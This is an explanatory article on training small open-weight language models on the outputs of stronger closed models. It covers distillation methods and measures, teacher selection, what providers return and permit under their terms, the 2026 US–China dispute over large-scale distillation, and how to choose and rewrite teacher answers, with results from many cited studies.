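# Training small open-weight models on the answers of stronger closed models: what transfers and what does not

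## What it means to train a small local model on a stronger closed one

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Here both are language models, which generate text. The student is small and open-weight, which means anyone can download its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and run or train it on their own machine. The teacher is a much stronger model that a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keeps on its own servers. A developer sends the teacher a prompt and trains the student to produce the text that comes back, or to make that text more likely relative to the student's own output.

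A developer who trains a small model on a closed one has what researchers call black-box access to the teacher. The developer gets the teacher's text but not its parameters or the probabilities behind its answer. The text may also leave out the reasoning trace, which is the working a model writes before it answers. For example, GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed teacher in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), returns only a final response.

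### A home-care agency's scheduler

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, October 2026) describes a case with most of the important features of this kind of training. It involves software that helps home-care agencies fill shifts. For each caregiver on an agency's books, a language model decides whether to contact them about a shift and gives a reason, making up to 1,000 decisions per shift. The production system used GPT-5.4-nano, a closed model. Wang wanted to replace that model with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters (8B), or the 4B version.

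Before training, 23% of the 8B model's outputs were malformed and the software could not use them. Its accuracy, measured against a professional scheduler's judgment, was 0.705, compared with 0.866 for the teacher. Wang then trained it on 11,621 of the teacher's recorded decisions. The malformed outputs disappeared and accuracy rose to 0.888, slightly above the teacher's. After the same training, the 4B model still produced malformed output 12% of the time.

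This is a favorable case because the task is narrow and GPT-5.4-nano is a small closed model, so the student had a smaller gap to close than it would with a frontier model. All the figures come from replaying old cases, and one scheduler supplied all the human labels. The trained model approved 27.3% of the caregivers whom the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the teacher.

The most obvious reason to train a small local model is cost. Wang estimates that a thousand decisions cost $1.90 to $7.70 with the teacher and $0.19 to $0.38 with the trained 8B model, assuming the 8B model's GPU is never idle. An agency with only a few shifts to fill would save less. The trained model is also faster, with a median decision time of 2.9 seconds instead of 7.1. The difference can be much larger on a laptop. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) timed an 8B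 reasoning model at 39 seconds per news article and its 0.6B student at 0.8 seconds.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, add privacy and legal compliance to the reasons for using a local model. A local model keeps clients' records on site once it replaces the closed model, but any private records in the training prompts have already gone to the closed model's provider.

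A developer who holds a model's weights can also retrain it when the task changes, and nobody else can withdraw it. Thinking Machines, a company that rents out model training, has retired both demonstration models in its guide *On-Policy Distillation* from its service, according to a June 2026 note in the guide. Both are open-weight, so anyone with a copy can keep using them.

Memory limits the student's size, and training a model takes more memory than running it. According to the University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*, running a 4B model on a prompt of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 11 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 2.8 GB at 4 bits. Lower precision generally makes a model less capable, as Google warns in its documentation for the newer Gemma 4. Laptops can hold models somewhat larger than 8B. In June 2026, Google released a 12B model for machines with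 at least 16 GB of memory, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*.

### What training changes

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model is a policy in the sense that it gives the probability of each next output in a situation. Suppose that after one caregiver's record the student puts 0.6 on "approve", 0.3 on "reject" and 0.1 on tokens that break the required format. In ten runs on that record, it will approve about six times. Training changes these probabilities, since the student doesn't store a single answer.

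Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moves them toward a given answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it adjusts the policy $\pi$ to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's earlier tokens. A token to which the student already gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to this sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The pressure is greatest where the student would have written something else. Wang used SFT alone.

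Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check, such as a known result or a set of software tests, instead of a model answer. The student makes several complete attempts at the same prompt, called rollouts, and each scores 1 if it passes the check or 0 if it fails. In the common version that Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, a rollout's weight in training is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two rollouts in eight pass, each pass gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, their scores are identical, so the prompt has no effect on the update.

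SFT on a teacher's answers is off-policy, meaning that another model wrote the training text. RLVR is on-policy because the student writes the text itself. Thinking Machines compares SFT to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions a novice rarely reaches. A student that makes a mistake early in an answer then has to continue a text unlike those it trained on, and the errors compound. On-policy reinforcement learning is more like playing without a coach, since the player learns from their own positions but finds out only who won. On-policy distillation aims to combine training on the student's own text with detailed feedback by having the teacher grade every token the student writes.

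| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback | What the teacher must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher answers | Teacher | On every token | Text |
| RLVR | Student | One score per attempt | Nothing |
| On-policy distillation, standard form | Student | On every token | Its probabilities for the student's tokens |

The last cell is a problem for anyone with a closed teacher, because the standard form of on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for the tokens the student generates, and black-box access does not provide them.

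### One cycle

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that uses only text from the teacher. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were four open-weight models of 3B to 14B parameters. If the method were applied to the home-care task, the student might read a shift and a caregiver's record and approve the caregiver, overlooking a clash with another booking. The teacher, given the same prompt, would return a rejection that mentions the clash. The two answers would form a pair, with the teacher's as the positive and the student's as the negative. Direct preference optimization (DPO) would then update the student to make the positive more likely relative to the negative, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the student. In practice, the developer collects thousands of pairs first and trains on them in batches.

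Training does not update the teacher, and in this version the teacher never receives the student's attempts. Kou and colleagues similarly limit costs by querying the teacher once per prompt and doing all the sampling and updating on local machines. If the teacher instead graded eight student attempts on each of 10,000 prompts, the developer would pay for 80,000 judgments rather than 10,000 answers.

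Because the teacher is fixed, its errors also persist through training. *SODA* relies on the teacher's answer being better almost every time, which is reasonable when the teacher is much stronger than the student. In the home-care case, about 13% of the teacher's decisions were wrong by the scheduler's standards. When Wang re-ran the teacher on 150 of its recorded prompts, it repeated its earlier decision only 72.7% of the time.

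Still, training on text from a closed model can greatly improve a small one. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), the student was Llama-3.2-3B and the teachers were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student scored 0.76% before this training. Training on questions and bare answers raised its score to 3.43%, while training on the teachers' written working raised it to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH set, the gain over bare answers was much smaller. Training on written working brought the score to between 12% and 16%, compared with 11% for bare answers.

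The basic method predates chat models. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) ran a large translation model over its training sentences, kept its highest-scoring translations, and trained a smaller model on them as if they were the reference text. The smaller model ran ten times faster with little loss of quality. In 2023 developers applied the same idea to chat, training Alpaca on an OpenAI model's answers and Vicuna on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Within months, Gudibande and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained this way picked up the stronger model's style more than its accuracy.

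### Two measures

Let $p$ be the chance that a model solves a given problem in one attempt. That is its pass@1 on the problem. The chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used this measure on Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Three of the problems shown in the paper had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For a hundred attempts, the formula gives almost 1 for the first two and 0.39 for the third.

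Pass@1 is what a user can expect from the next answer. Pass@k at a large $k$ measures reach, the share of problems that the model can solve at all within a realistic number of tries. Training can push the two in opposite directions, as an invented test of two problems makes clear:

| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.997 |
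| After training | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The trained model does much better by the usual score but can no longer solve problem B at all. RLVR can cause this kind of loss. At a success rate of 0.02, a group of eight attempts contains no success 85% of the time, so problem A drives most of the updates. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, argue that such updates can further lower the success rate on the hard problem. The effect they measured was far milder than the one in the invented example. RLVR on a 1.5B model raised its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 60.6% to 74.2%, while pass@256 went from 97.2% to 97.0%.

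The pass@k formula applies to each problem separately, and the results are then averaged. Putting the trained model's mean of 0.45 into the formula gives almost exactly 1, when the true figure is 0.50. Using an estimate of $p$ from a limited sample also gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n$ samples per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ over the problems.

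The measure also means little when a model can guess the answer. Tossing a coin on the home-care task would give a pass@10 of 0.999. Even in mathematics, a wrong argument can end in the right number, so Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked the written working by hand on some of the hardest problems.

The other measure compares the student with its teacher. The share of the gap closed is

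$$\frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}.$$

In a September 2026 experiment by Acikgoz and colleagues, a 4B student model's score on a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 18.89% to 29.19%. Its teacher, an open-weight 14B model, scored 42.11%, so the student closed 44.4% of the gap.

The ratio can mislead without the raw gain beside it. With an 8B teacher, the same experimenters' 0.6B and 4B students gained almost the same amount, 12.65 and 12.60 points, but closed 33.4% and 59.4% of the gap because the smaller student started much further behind. Chaganti adds that the ratio becomes unstable when teacher and student start close together, and that one overall figure can hide large differences between individual measures. That 0.6B news summarizer closed 58% of the gap in overall summary quality, but 92% on length and only 12%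 on faithfulness to the article.

The share can also pass 100%, as in the home-care case, where it was about 114%. Wang thinks the teacher behaved like a noisy annotator. If the teacher's errors are partly random, a student trained on thousands of its decisions can learn the general pattern without copying all of the errors. This doesn't work for errors the teacher makes every time.

### What the developer has to decide

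The home-care developer already had a teacher, a set of its answers and a scheduler to check the result. A developer starting from nothing has to choose a teacher, and find out what its provider returns and whether the terms of service permit training on it. The developer then has to decide how to prompt the teacher and filter its answers, and whether to train the student on those answers alone or on pairs that include the student's own failures. Two further questions are how a teacher that returns only text can correct the student's own attempts, and what changes when the task is a long chain of actions instead of a single reply.

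After training, the developer has to test whether the student gained ability or only the teacher's manner, and which abilities did not transfer. Another question is whether self-improvement, in which the student trains on its own checked attempts without the teacher's answers, would have done as well.

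## Choosing a teacher model, and what its provider shows and permits

The strongest model a developer can afford is not always the best teacher. This problem predates language models. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which Cho and Hariharan found that more accurate teachers did not reliably train better students. With language models, the outcome depends on the student's size, how the teacher writes, and whether the two models descend from the same parent.

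### Long reasoning and very small students

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten open-weight students of 0.5B to 70B parameters on worked solutions to problems from the MATH set. One set of solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that writes long traces, trying several routes and backtracking when one fails. Another came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size that writes short ones. In a second comparison, the teachers were Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-3B. All the training was SFT, and the score was average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in percent:

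| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of 3B or less learned more from short traces, and larger ones learned more from long traces. The Llama students followed the same pattern, although the 3B one scored only 0.6 points lower with long traces than with short ones. The threshold was about 3B for trace length but lower for teacher size, and both 3B students did slightly better with the 72B teacher.

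Some of these differences are too small to mean much. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the average by about 0.7 points. The Qwen 3B student scored just 0.3 points higher with the larger teacher than with the small one. Its small teacher was the same model as the student, so it learned about as much from its own solutions as from those of a model 24 times its size. The design probably understates what a strong teacher can offer, because the experimenters kept only the problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved, which excluded any hard problems that only the stronger one could solve.

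Li and colleagues suspect that small student models lack the background knowledge to follow complex reasoning. Long traces hurt a 1.5B model specialized in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size. Small students can also copy the length of a trace without its benefits. In one example, the student trained on long traces kept repeating itself and never stopped.

Mixing one part long traces with four parts short raised the Qwen 3B student to 45.9%, compared with 43.4% for short traces alone and 40.3% for long ones alone. Its answers averaged 1,249 tokens, against 576 after training on short traces and 3,385 after training on long ones. Mixing answers from the large and small teachers in the same ratio gave 45.8%. The Llama 3B student gained about two points over short traces alone. The one-to-four ratio scored best on the same five tests that measured the gain, so part of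 the improvement may come from selecting the ratio on those tests.

When trained on long traces from a newer reasoning model, a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen 3B student scored 33.5%, nearly seven points below its result with QwQ.

### When a strong teacher's feedback misleads

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (July 2026) tested how teacher strength affects on-policy distillation, where the teacher grades the student's own attempts. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without chat training. The four teachers were the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and a version of each with further RLVR. The 4B model with RLVR was the strongest teacher, followed by the 1.7B model with RLVR.

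In the paper's training curves, the strongest teacher produced the weakest student, which stayed near 2% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The student of the 1.7B RLVR teacher finished ahead of all the others. The students of the two ordinary teachers improved quickly at first but soon leveled off, so progress in the first training steps was a poor guide to which teacher would produce the best student.

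To explain this, Wang and colleagues measure what they call informativeness. For an attempt $y$ of $T$ tokens by the student, they first compute

$$\bar d(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

which is high when the teacher gives the student's tokens more probability than the student did. Informativeness is the average of $\bar d$ over correct attempts minus its average over wrong ones. Suppose correct attempts average −0.5 and wrong ones −0.3. Informativeness is then −0.2, and the feedback favors the wrong attempts, even though the teacher would solve the problems easily by itself. This can happen when a weak student reaches a right answer by a route that the teacher would rarely take.

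Informativeness stayed near zero for the two ordinary teachers and below zero for the strongest one. For the 1.7B RLVR teacher, it started below zero and rose above it at about the time its student pulled ahead. Four training runs are weak evidence that the measure predicts success, especially since the student's own progress affects the measure.

The failure also looks much smaller in the paper's final scores than in its curves. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests, on which the untrained student averaged 4.5%. "Clipped" and "compressed" refer to two ways of limiting extreme feedback on single tokens.

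| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student, plain method | Student, clipped | Student, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B with RLVR | 50.2 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-4B with RLVR | 65.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

With the strongest teacher and clipping, the student's final score on AIME 2025 is 13.5%, although the curve for that setting stays near 2%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The weaker teacher's student scored 13.7%, so the stronger teacher's 15-point lead did not improve the student's final score. Using the best result for each teacher, the student closed 57% of the gap to the weaker teacher and 39% of the gap to the stronger one.

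The ranking of teachers also changed with the student. When Wang and colleagues replaced the base model with the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, the 4B teacher gave better results on three of four competition tests. Its average lead was about one point, and nearly all of that came from a five-point lead on AIME 2025. A student seems better able to learn from a strong teacher when it already writes somewhat like that teacher.

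### Teachers and students with a common origin

A student resembles its teacher most when both started as the same model. Li, Kong and colleagues (August 2026) tested how much this matters in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*. They call two models same-origin when they share a starting checkpoint, meaning one saved set of parameters, and one or both then received further training. Under this strict definition, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B have different origins, although one company built both in the same family.

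One student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Other developers had made its same-origin teacher, Polaris-7B, by training that same model further. The other teacher, Light-R1-14B, was twice the size and more accurate on the mathematics tests, but it had a different origin. After on-policy distillation on English mathematics problems, the student trained with Polaris-7B came close to its teacher's accuracy. The student trained with Light-R1-14B was much weaker, and on long problems made by chaining shorter ones, it did barely better than before distillation.

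The difference was larger outside the training subject. Same-origin students trained only on mathematics prompts approached their teachers' level in programming, and those trained on programming or science prompts did so in mathematics. A student with a teacher of different origin improved mostly at the kind of task it had practiced, and training on mathematics prompts helped its programming much less than training on programming prompts did.

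Li and colleagues found a likely reason by comparing the 16 most probable next tokens of teacher and student. Same-origin pairs shared more of these tokens at the start, and the overlap grew during training. In the other pairs, trained with the same objective, the overlap stayed flat or fell. The student can apparently match its teacher on the prompts it trained on without becoming more like it in general.

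A same-origin teacher also passes on its weaknesses. JustRL-1.5B is strong in mathematics but worse at science than the 1.5B student it taught, and training lowered the student's science score.

In these comparisons, the teacher of different origin was also larger, so the experiments do not fully separate the effects of origin and size. They tested mathematics, programming, science and instruction following, but not tool use or agents that interact with an environment.

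### How far these results apply to a closed teacher

A closed teacher and an open-weight student normally start from different checkpoints, because the provider has not released the one behind its model. Even an open-weight model from the same company may come from a different checkpoint. The exception is a closed service built by further training a public model. If the service's owner names that model, a developer can start the student from it too.

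The two 2026 experiments used token-by-token probabilities from open-weight teachers. Someone with a closed teacher can't compute informativeness, and the sizes of the effects may differ when the student learns from text alone. Li, Kong and their colleagues report that problems the teacher never solved were as useful for training as problems it always solved, but it would be risky to assume the same for a closed teacher. Their finding makes sense when the teacher only scores the student's tokens. In SFT on a closed teacher's answers, the student learns to write the teacher's wrong answers.

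The 2025 experiments are closer to training on a closed model because their students learned only from the teachers' text. They also suggest that the smallest students lose little when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. A 1.5B student did better when trained on short solutions than on long traces, while long traces gave a 7B student 1.7 points and a 32B student 13.7.

The warning about narrow transfer probably does apply. A student trained only on scheduling prompts will probably not write customer letters as well as the teacher, so a developer who needs both should collect prompts for both.

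The developer can compare closed teachers in a small, cheap trial, since nobody has a formula that picks the best one in advance. The trial sends the same few hundred prompts to two or three candidates, including a cheaper model, trains a copy of the student on each set of answers, and tests the copies on tasks held back from training. In the home-care case, a small closed model was a good enough teacher.

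### What closed models return

Every provider returns the final answer. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withheld the full reasoning traces of their newest reasoning models and offered at most a summary written for the user. Anthropic did not supply token probabilities. OpenAI and Google supplied them for some models, but only for a few likely tokens at each position.

Even when an interface returns probabilities, they are normally for text the teacher has just written, whereas standard on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. The two models may also split text into tokens differently, in which case their probabilities can't be compared directly token by token.

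| What the developer receives | What it allows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | SFT on answers, preference pairs, written grades or corrections from the teacher | Training on the teacher's reasoning trace, standard on-policy distillation |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | The same, plus training on the summary as a short explanation | Training on the full trace, standard on-policy distillation |
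| Answer and probabilities for a few likely tokens | The same as for a final answer, plus partly matching the teacher's probabilities on its own text | Standard on-policy distillation |
| The model's parameters | All of these methods, including standard on-policy distillation | Nothing on technical grounds |

When the reasoning trace is hidden, the final answer can still include a worked solution, for example to a mathematics problem. Because that solution is written for a reader, it may leave out the false starts and checks in the trace. A summary of the trace leaves out even more, and a student model trained on summaries learns to write them.

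Providers continue to tighten access. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic introduced safeguards against large-scale distillation in October 2026, including limits on changing the earlier part of a conversation. Protections can look stronger than they are when researchers test them only right after a student model has been trained on the teacher's answers.

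### What the terms permit

A developer who can obtain a teacher model's answers may not have permission to train on them. OpenAI's 2025 business terms barred customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products. They made an exception for models that mainly classify or organize data, provided the customer did not distribute them or offer them commercially to others. Customers could also use outputs to fine-tune models within OpenAI's service, but that doesn't help someone who wants a local model.

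Anthropic's commercial terms in the same year barred customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models. Its usage policy was stricter and prohibited training an AI model on Claude's inputs and outputs without prior authorization. Google's terms for the Gemini API barred developers from using the service to develop models that compete with it.

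None of these restrictions contained a general exemption for research or for models that stay inside a company. Many academic researchers have published papers on student models trained on GPT, Claude or Gemini outputs, but publication doesn't show that the provider agreed. A researcher who plans to release the trained model or the collected answers has more reason to ask for written permission, because anyone could then use them to build a competitor.

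For internal use, the model's purpose matters most. An in-house classifier that sorts incoming documents fits OpenAI's exception fairly well. A general assistant that replaces a company's ChatGPT subscription is much harder to distinguish from a competing model, even if nobody outside the company uses it. The home-care model falls between the two because it sorts caregivers into two groups but also writes reasons. A software vendor that sold access to it could lose the exception. Under Anthropic's policy, the safe course in all three cases is to get authorization first.

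Providers revise their terms, and the terms for a consumer subscription may differ from those for a business account. The developer should read the version that applies to the account and save a copy with the date the answers were collected. An open-weight teacher with a permissive license avoids most of these problems. DeepSeek, for instance, released R1 under the MIT license in January 2025 and expressly allowed its use for distillation. The developer can also get token probabilities from such a teacher, and its provider may have released smaller models trained from the same checkpoint.

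### The 2026 dispute over large-scale distillation

These restrictions became a matter of international politics in 2026. In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was extracting data from OpenAI's models for training, as *OpenAI Accuses DeepSeek of "Free-Riding" on US AI Innovation Through Model Distillation* (2026) reports. Anthropic made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax that month, according to Fortune (2026). In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memo alleging campaigns that let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Kratsios accused the company of distilling American models to build it. Hours later,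 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of doing so, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

In a joint advisory on September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, as Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Its commerce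 ministry had already rejected the claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, in a statement that CSET, a Georgetown University research center, published in translation. In July, some outside researchers were also unconvinced by those claims and pointed to a lack of evidence, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

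The United States has not yet made a rule on distillation itself. Zhou notes that by mid-October it had not put any of the companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over the allegations. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who says that providers' safeguards against distillation contributed to the delay of Z.AI's next flagship model. According to MeriTalk, the September advisory also recommended that providers subtly alter their answers when they suspect malicious distillation. A small developer whose account was wrongly flagged could receive worse training data without warning, which is another reason to check a sample of the teacher's answers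 before training on them.

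## Getting good answers from the teacher for the student to learn from

A teacher's answer is worth paying for only if the student can learn from it. Before querying the teacher, the developer can roughly estimate this by having the student attempt each prompt several times and counting its successes.

### Which prompts to send

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *PACED*, ran Qwen3-1.7B eight times on each problem in a mathematics training set. Its success rate was below 0.2 on about 17% of the problems and above 0.8 on about 32%. They then trained copies of this student on solutions from an 8B teacher. One copy gave every problem equal weight. Another used only the problems that the student had solved two to six times out of eight. In the version they recommend, each problem has a weight of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's success rate, so a problem it solves half the time counts most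 and one it always or never solves counts for nothing. The scores are in percent:

| Problems used | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.4 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| All, with equal weight | 76.8 | 21.2 | 17.0 |
| Solved 2 to 6 times out of 8 | 78.5 | 23.7 | 18.8 |
| All, weighted by $p(1-p)$ | 79.4 | 25.1 | 20.6 |

Filtering improved the scores while discarding about half the problems, so it could also halve the bill for teacher answers. With filtering, the student's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.4 points instead of 2.9. Compared with equal weights, weighting gained only about one problem out of 30 on each AIME test, but it gained 2.6 points on MATH-500, or 13 problems. These students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, and the gains may differ for students that learn only from the teacher's text.

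Xu and colleagues' explanation is that when the student is far from solving a set of problems, the corrections for different problems push its parameters in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. On problems it has mastered, the remaining corrections are small and specific to each problem, and these cancel too.

There is less reason to drop problems the student failed on every attempt than problems it always solves. A student that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row about two-thirds of the time. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that a prompt with no observed successes can still provide useful feedback on individual tokens. The teacher's success rate matters too, since a problem that neither model can solve yields no correct answer to learn from.

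People often waste money on prompts where the teacher and student already agree. *DeltaPrompts* (2026) found that in some sets of questions about charts and documents, the teacher and student gave the same distribution of answers on up to 69% of the prompts. Training on those prompts soon stopped helping.

Badly chosen prompts can make the student worse. In *Generalist Meets Specialists* (Kang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an 8B model that answers questions about traffic scenes scored 44.4% after reinforcement learning. Further training on demonstrations by Kimi K3 raised the score to 44.8% when the questions were ones the student did poorly on, but lowered it to 41.2% when they were chosen at random. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 0.4-point gain is little evidence of improvement.

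The source of the prompts can matter more than any of this. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *OpenThoughts*, mostly with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and 31,600 examples per run. The best source of programming questions gave an average score 17.2 points above the worst. Using the two best sources instead of sixteen added about five points. Selecting hard questions helped too. For programming, the best method was to keep the questions GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult, and for mathematics and science, to keep those that drew the longest answers from a model.

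A reasonable plan is to drop the prompts that the student always solves, spend most of the budget on those it sometimes solves, and include those it never solves only if the teacher solves them reliably. This requires a way to mark the student's attempts, which in the home-care case would mean comparing them with the scheduler's decisions.

### Fresh answers, rewrites and restated solutions

The simplest request gives the teacher the prompt and asks for a complete answer in the format the student must use. The teacher writes this fresh answer in its own style, and the student may find much of the wording improbable even when the content is within its reach. Perplexity measures how improbable. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the student's perplexity is

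$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for the student to predict. It is 1 if the student is certain of every token and 2 if it gives every token a probability of 0.5. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025), models' own outputs had an average perplexity of 1.16 on programming problems and 1.34 on MATH, while the solutions supplied with the data averaged 4.83. Models tended to lose more of their ability on other tasks when trained on text with higher perplexity.

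Text that is already fairly probable under the student model is easier to learn because improbable tokens produce the largest updates in SFT. Many of the improbable tokens in an unfamiliar answer reflect only a difference in wording, and learning them changes the student's parameters without making it more accurate. Improbable tokens are more likely to correct a mistake when the rest of the answer is close to what the student would write. However, choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity would often favor the student's own wrong answer.

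A rewrite is meant to change only what is wrong. The developer sends the teacher the student's attempt, with a correct solution if there is one, and asks for the smallest correction. *Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026) prompts the teacher to copy everything that is right word for word, keep the student's style and not mention that anything has changed. In that experiment the teacher only scores the student's tokens under this prompt, which requires access to the teacher's probabilities. A closed teacher could write out the correction instead.

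Teachers often fail to repair the drafts. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), the best teacher repaired 62% of them. Qwen3-14B repaired almost as many, changing about 30% of the tokens in the drafts it repaired. The repair rate was also a poor guide to how well the student did afterward. On questions from a set not used in training, the 8B student answered 68.6% correctly after learning from Qwen3-14B's edits, but 62.4% after learning from the edits of the teacher with the highest repair rate.

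In the third approach, the student writes the answer. In *Learning Like Humans*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) call this expert-guided self-reformulation. They used reinforcement learning to train their student, Qwen2.5-7B, on 6,894 mathematics problems that it solved 10% to 90% of the time and 3,000 that it never solved in 32 attempts. The student made eight attempts at each problem. If all eight failed, it tried again with a reference answer in its prompt, either alone or with a full solution, and four of these guided attempts replaced four of the failures.

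On 300 problems, the reference solutions had the highest perplexity throughout training. The guided attempts came much closer to what the student wrote unaided. The test results, in percent, are pass@8 on the two AIME tests and pass@1 on the others:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 32.5 | 15.4 |
| SFT | 70.8 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 35.0 | 16.9 |
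| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 72.4 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 45.0 | 18.0 |
| RL with reference solutions inserted directly | 66.0 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 30.0 | 18.7 |
| RL with attempts guided by the answer | 72.6 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 21.0 |
| RL with attempts guided by answer and solution | 79.4 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 57.5 | 24.6 |

Restating the full solution beat plain reinforcement learning on every test. The most reliable gain was seven points on MATH-500, or 35 problems. The comparison with direct insertion is less fair, because that run treated the reference solutions as if the student had written them, which distorts the updates. Direct insertion also looks much better when the student has 32 attempts, solving 93.2% of MATH-500, compared with 93.4% for guided attempts and 89.4% for the untrained model. The inserted solutions apparently helped the student solve more problems over many attempts but made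 its first answer less reliable.

Xu and colleagues have a large model solve a problem and a smaller teacher from the student's own family restate the solution. A developer could use a closed model to solve the problem and an open-weight model to restate the solution, and the open-weight model would also supply token probabilities. All the trained students in their table learned from restated solutions, so the table does not show how much the restating helped.

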